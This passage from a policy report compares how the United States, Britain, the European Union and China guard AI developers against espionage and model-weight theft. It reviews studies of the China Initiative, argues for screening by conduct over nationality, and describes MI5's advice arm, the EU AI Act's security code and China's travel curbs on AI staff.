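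The published version of the study found that 900 Chinese scientists left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023). Stanford's China economics centre, SCCEI, puts the rise after 2018 at 75 per cent and says two-thirds of those who left went to China. But the initiative can't account for the whole increase, because returns to China had been growing steadily for years before it began, as Chinese universities became richer and better.

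Two other studies compare scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with scientists who had worked only with other foreigners. They measure how much each group changed after 2018, which cancels out anything that affected both equally. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) looks at investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. These ran alongside the China Initiative and involved at least 214 scientists. The study followed 35,140 life scientists with Chinese co-authors and 78,086 without. Relative to the second group, the first published only about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers, but citations to those papers fell by about 10 per cent. The pandemic might have hurt work with China more than other work, although the decline began in 2019, before Covid.

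Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, covered science and engineering more widely, so their results are more relevant to AI. They matched 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with scientists in other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the second, a difference of about 200 people. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

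Many scientists changed topics, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics protected some scientists' funding but, on average, not that of scientists of Asian descent, whom the researchers identified from their names. The study can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of otherwise worsening relations between the United States and China after 2018. It also counts anyone who publishes nothing for three years as lost, which would include an AI researcher who joined a secretive company.

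None of these studies tried to measure how many thefts the investigations prevented, and that information is mostly classified or unknown.

### The officials' reply

Evanina gave the initiative its fullest defence at the workshop. He said the Justice Department chose the name because 92 per cent of the investigations involved China, and that the FBI opens cases on information from universities and doesn't target ethnic groups or "go searching". In his view the work never stopped. He said leads about foreign interference in science had risen by 25 per cent since 2020 and twice as many agents and lawyers were working on them. John Gannon, a former senior intelligence official, countered that the initiative had made researchers feel under suspicion, while very few cases reached court.

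The 92 per cent figure deserves some weight, because China runs the largest effort. But it is a share of investigations, and those depend partly on what universities choose to report. A university that has heard many warnings about China will report more Chinese cases. The figure is also almost no guide to the chance that a particular Chinese engineer is a spy, because nearly all of a developer's Chinese employees could be honest even if every thief there were Chinese.

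Durant makes a stronger argument for paying attention to nationality, which is that foreign researchers often can't refuse requests for help from their home country's security services. Lyons adds that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence requests, and that the authorities can put pressure on relatives or stop someone from leaving the country. An engineer with parents in Nanjing is easier to threaten than one with parents in Toronto, and a sensible security team would take that into account.

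### Conduct or nationality?

Citizenship is a rough measure of that danger. An American citizen with parents in Nanjing is as exposed as a Chinese citizen with parents there, and a Chinese citizen whose close family all live in Vancouver is less exposed. An employer can ask everyone directly about relatives, money and travel.

The known cases also favour looking at conduct. Ahmad Abouammo, who sold Twitter users' information to Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen, as were Lieber, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. A ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have missed all four. It would also have missed the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, if the charge is true. Linwei Ding is Chinese, but it was his undisclosed second company that should have alarmed Google. These are only a few cases, and nobody appears to have tested which kind of screening catches more spies.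 But a nationality ban would remove a large share of the people who build the models, so justifying one would take much better evidence than anyone has published.

Screening by conduct can become screening by nationality. The military technology rules that Just Security recommends as a model treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens as "substantive contacts". Read strictly, that covers any employee who regularly visits and phones family there. A developer should give such contacts little weight when the employee has disclosed them, and far more to a hidden salary, an undeclared company or a lie about either.

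Staff and researchers also need a safe way to disclose foreign pressure. Lyons proposes that researchers under pressure from Beijing should be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. Companies could similarly protect the jobs of employees who come forward. If an engineer says that an official has visited her parents and asked about her work, her employer may have to limit her access for a while, but it should keep her on full pay and help her talk to the FBI. Dismissing her would discourage others from reporting similar visits.

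## How do other governments divide the work?

If a foreign official pressed an engineer's parents for details of her work, she would report it to the FBI if she worked in San Francisco, or to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, if she worked in London. The FBI can investigate the official's contacts and arrest them, but MI5 can only investigate. Americans who argue over whether the FBI or the Director of National Intelligence should lead mostly assume that the agency catching spies at home will also have police powers, but Britain has kept counterintelligence and policing separate since 1909. The European Union has no counterintelligence agency of its own and relies on regulating AI developers, while China gives one ministry most of the powers that Western governments divide.

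### Britain's security service and its advisers

MI5 has more than 5,000 staff, but they can't detain anyone, so it relies on the police to make arrests. The police's Counter Terrorism Policing network also deals with hostile acts by states such as Russia, China and Iran. MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, but the government can't tell it whom to investigate. It needs approval from both a minister and an independent judge to use its most intrusive methods.

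Suppose the engineer who copied 600 files and advised a start-up in Shenzhen had worked in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. MI5 could get permission to listen to his calls by showing that this was necessary for national security and proportionate, whereas the FBI would have to show that he was probably the agent of a foreign power to get a secret wiretap. But British prosecutors generally can't use intercepted calls as evidence, so the police would have to build their case from other material, such as the company's access logs.

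MI5 can't make arrests, so it can't judge itself by them, which avoids one of the faults that critics find in the FBI. Its head, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that investigations of threats from foreign states had risen by 35 per cent in a year, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but the rise could be due to more spies or to more officers looking for them.

The disadvantage is that a case has to pass through several organisations. In September 2025 prosecutors dropped charges that Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry had passed information to China, which both men denied. The chief prosecutor blamed officials who would not testify that China had been a threat to national security at the time. Giving MI5 the power of arrest wouldn't have produced that testimony, which weakens any argument from this case for putting investigators and prosecutors closer together. The charges also relied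 on a 1911 law about helping an "enemy", which Parliament has since replaced.

MI5 also has an advice arm, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which the government created in 2023 to help businesses and universities with physical security and staff vetting. NPSA advisers work in the same organisation as the officers who follow foreign spies, so they can learn from them which methods spies are currently using. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice on computer security. It does different work from the American counterintelligence centre with the same initials.

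Neither body can force a company to act, so the government has used funding to encourage better security. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* describes a scheme that pays part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 young technology companies. *November cyber roundup*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, says a wider £130 million package includes work by both bodies to help critical businesses protect their intellectual property.

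The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models and looks for ways around their safeguards. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In January 2026 the institute, the cyber centre and the technology ministry announced a joint research programme on protecting model weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asks companies for ideas on preventing unauthorised copying, proving that a server is running the approved weights, and spotting intruders on the fast links between AI chips. Funding research into equipment that developers can't yet buy is a sensible use of public money, though it will be a while before anyone can install that equipment.

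### What British law can compel

Section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* made it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant copied, kept or passed on a secret without permission, and knew or should have known this. They must also show that the defendant either acted on a foreign power's behalf, and knew or should have known it, or intended to benefit one.

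The offence is broader than its American counterpart in at least one way, because it covers information that a company would be expected to guard, even if it didn't. A careless start-up therefore gets the same protection as a careful one, which removes one reason to be careful.

But it probably wouldn't have caught Linwei Ding, because British prosecutors would have had the same difficulty linking his copying to Beijing. They would also have had a weaker fallback, the laws on fraud or computer misuse, because Britain has no general crime of stealing trade secrets.

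The British government has more direct power over investors. Buyers must notify it of certain deals in 17 sensitive areas, including AI, whereas notifying the American investment committee is often voluntary. The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), it issued final orders in only nine cases and blocked one deal, and 98.9 per cent of deals went ahead without intervention. The government now plans to require fewer notifications for AI and more for data centres. That seems reasonable because so many ordinary companies use AI, provided the narrower definition of AI still covers a small firm with a valuable training method.

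UK universities get their own advice from the Research Collaboration Advice Team. The team has 19 staff, and since March 2022 it has worked with more than 155 institutions and managed over 500 cases, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). AI is among the subjects it advises on most. Using the team is voluntary and it is "not an enforcement body", which may be why university staff bring most of the detailed cases to it themselves. But it has only 13 advisers, or one for about 12 institutions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, wants the government to expand the team, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*.

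### Shared advice from the Five Eyes

Britain's advice to start-ups is part of a joint effort by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services met in California and agreed on five principles for technology companies: knowing the threats, and securing their business environment, products, partnerships and growth. A year later the Five Eyes launched shared guidance, which ODNI announced in the United States in *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024).

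Each country publishes its own version of the guidance, according to *Secure Innovation*, from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS). A founder with offices in Auckland and London should therefore get much the same advice in both. The guidance is useful to a 15-person company that has never thought about who might want its code. A leading developer already employs former intelligence officers, who will learn little from it. The developer lacks specific warnings about who is targeting it, and those can't go into a public leaflet.

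### The European Union's rules for developers

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer at Mistral, the leading French developer, France's domestic security service, which has police powers, would investigate. If the engineer moved to a start-up in Berlin, the case would pass to the German domestic security service, which does not have police powers.

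The EU does have power over anyone who sells AI in Europe. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect the models and the buildings and computers that hold them. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were to follow a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, enough to change the decision of the hypothetical developer that wouldn't spend $200 million on protection.

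A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what counts as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it has. Signatories set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to withstand. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires these to include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

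The minimum is therefore close to RAND's level 3. The code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services. A frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect them to target it, but it sets its own security goal, so the Commission would have to argue that the goal was too low. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its protections didn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept that from a signatory.

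The code is more specific about methods. Signatories run background checks on people who could obtain unreleased weights, teach staff to recognise insider threats and check training data for signs of tampering. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The abandoned American rule on exporting weights had a similar exemption. The code gives algorithmic secrets far less protection.

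Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This includes the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, which California's law does not cover. But the AI Office has no counterintelligence officers. Even if a company reported a theft in Paris to the office promptly and accurately, the French security service might not learn of it unless the company or the office told it.

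The Act applies wherever a developer keeps its models, so American companies that sell in Europe have a legal duty to protect weights stored in the United States. No federal law imposes a similar duty. The AI Office would probably have to check compliance from documents, since it can't send inspectors into an American data centre.

### China's travel limits

China's Ministry of State Security spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and can arrest them, so it does work that the United States splits between the CIA and the FBI. It reports to the Communist Party's top body for legal and political affairs, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

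The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a September 2026 article that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect "key national data, trade secrets, and citizens' personal privacy" (The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*). But he put threats to the political system first among six risks, and much of the article concerns the Party's control of AI in general (translated by Cowhig, 2026). Protecting companies from theft is only one of the ministry's interests, and may not be the main one.

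The ministry also issues public warnings, such as one in June about "AI relay platforms", which give Chinese users access to many models, including foreign ones, through one account. According to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, some platforms keep what users type and sell it to other developers as training data, and others send it abroad without the security checks that Chinese law requires. Some of these platforms are presumably the resellers that American developers are trying to shut out, so both countries have reasons to object to them.

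China's most unusual measure is to restrict foreign travel by its AI staff. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials decide who needs approval based on their importance to the country, whatever their rank. By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources, who didn't know how many staff the limits cover.

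Since September 15, 2026, a published regulation has separately allowed the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger its industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Officials should give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold both for reasons of national security. The regulation sets no time limit for this kind of ban.

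Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who advise companies on the regulation, stress that nobody can lose the right to leave just because of their job or employer, which is a fair reading of the text. But the travel approvals that Bloomberg described seem to depend on people's jobs, so the published safeguards may not help the engineers whom the government most wants to keep at home. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks the rules, had found no reported use of the new technology ban by early November.

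China's government can also undo business deals. It ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated. Later rules let the government review transfers of assets abroad and order investors to sell their shares, The Jerusalem Post reports.

Travel limits address the risk that researchers will carry valuable methods abroad in their heads, which Western governments mostly leave alone. They don't stop hackers, or a foreign intelligence officer who recruits an engineer in Hangzhou. They may also drive people away, a concern Bloomberg's reports raise too, because ambitious graduates who expect to lose their freedom to travel once they become important have a good reason to leave before then. An American version would be worse, because so many researchers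 at American laboratories have family abroad and could work elsewhere.

### Could the United States copy any of this?

| Question | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns companies? | MI5's advice arm and the cyber centre | Member states | Ministry of State Security |
| Who investigates spies? | MI5, with the police | Member states | Ministry of State Security |
| Who sets security standards for AI? | Several bodies, as advice only | The EU, through the AI Act and its code | The internet regulator and other ministries |
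| Who can compel? | Ministers, over investments; police and courts, over suspects | The Commission, over developers; member states, over suspects | The government, over companies, staff and some relatives |
| Who coordinates? | The Cabinet Office, for ministers | Nobody across regulation and counterintelligence | The Communist Party |

Britain's MI5, whose officers can't make arrests, is the clearest alternative to the FBI. A frightened engineer might speak more freely to one of them, and a company might worry less that asking for advice will lead to a criminal case. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission advised against creating an American MI5, partly because of the danger to civil liberties and partly because the FBI could connect intelligence with criminal cases. Those reasons still apply. A new service would also spend its first years hiring, and developers would have one more agency to deal with.

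MI5's advice arm would be easier to copy. The FBI could set up a permanent staff who help companies vet employees and secure their buildings, learn from the agents who investigate spies, and handle no cases themselves. Companies might still tell these advisers less than British companies tell MI5's, because the advisers would work for a police force. The FBI could make companies less wary by publishing rules on when an adviser must pass information to an investigator.

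Congress could also follow the EU in requiring developers to name the attackers they plan to withstand. The requirement would work better if an intelligence agency helped set the minimum they must plan for. That is difficult in the EU because the intelligence belongs to 27 governments, but it would be much less difficult in the United States.

None of these governments has published a success rate. Britain counts notifications, investigations and meetings with universities, and its university team's evidence of improvement comes from a survey in which institutions rated themselves. These figures don't show whether fewer secrets are being stolen, and China publishes even less.

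Other governments also have few chances to test their arrangements on AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and France has Mistral, but most British and European experience of protecting technology comes from other industries.
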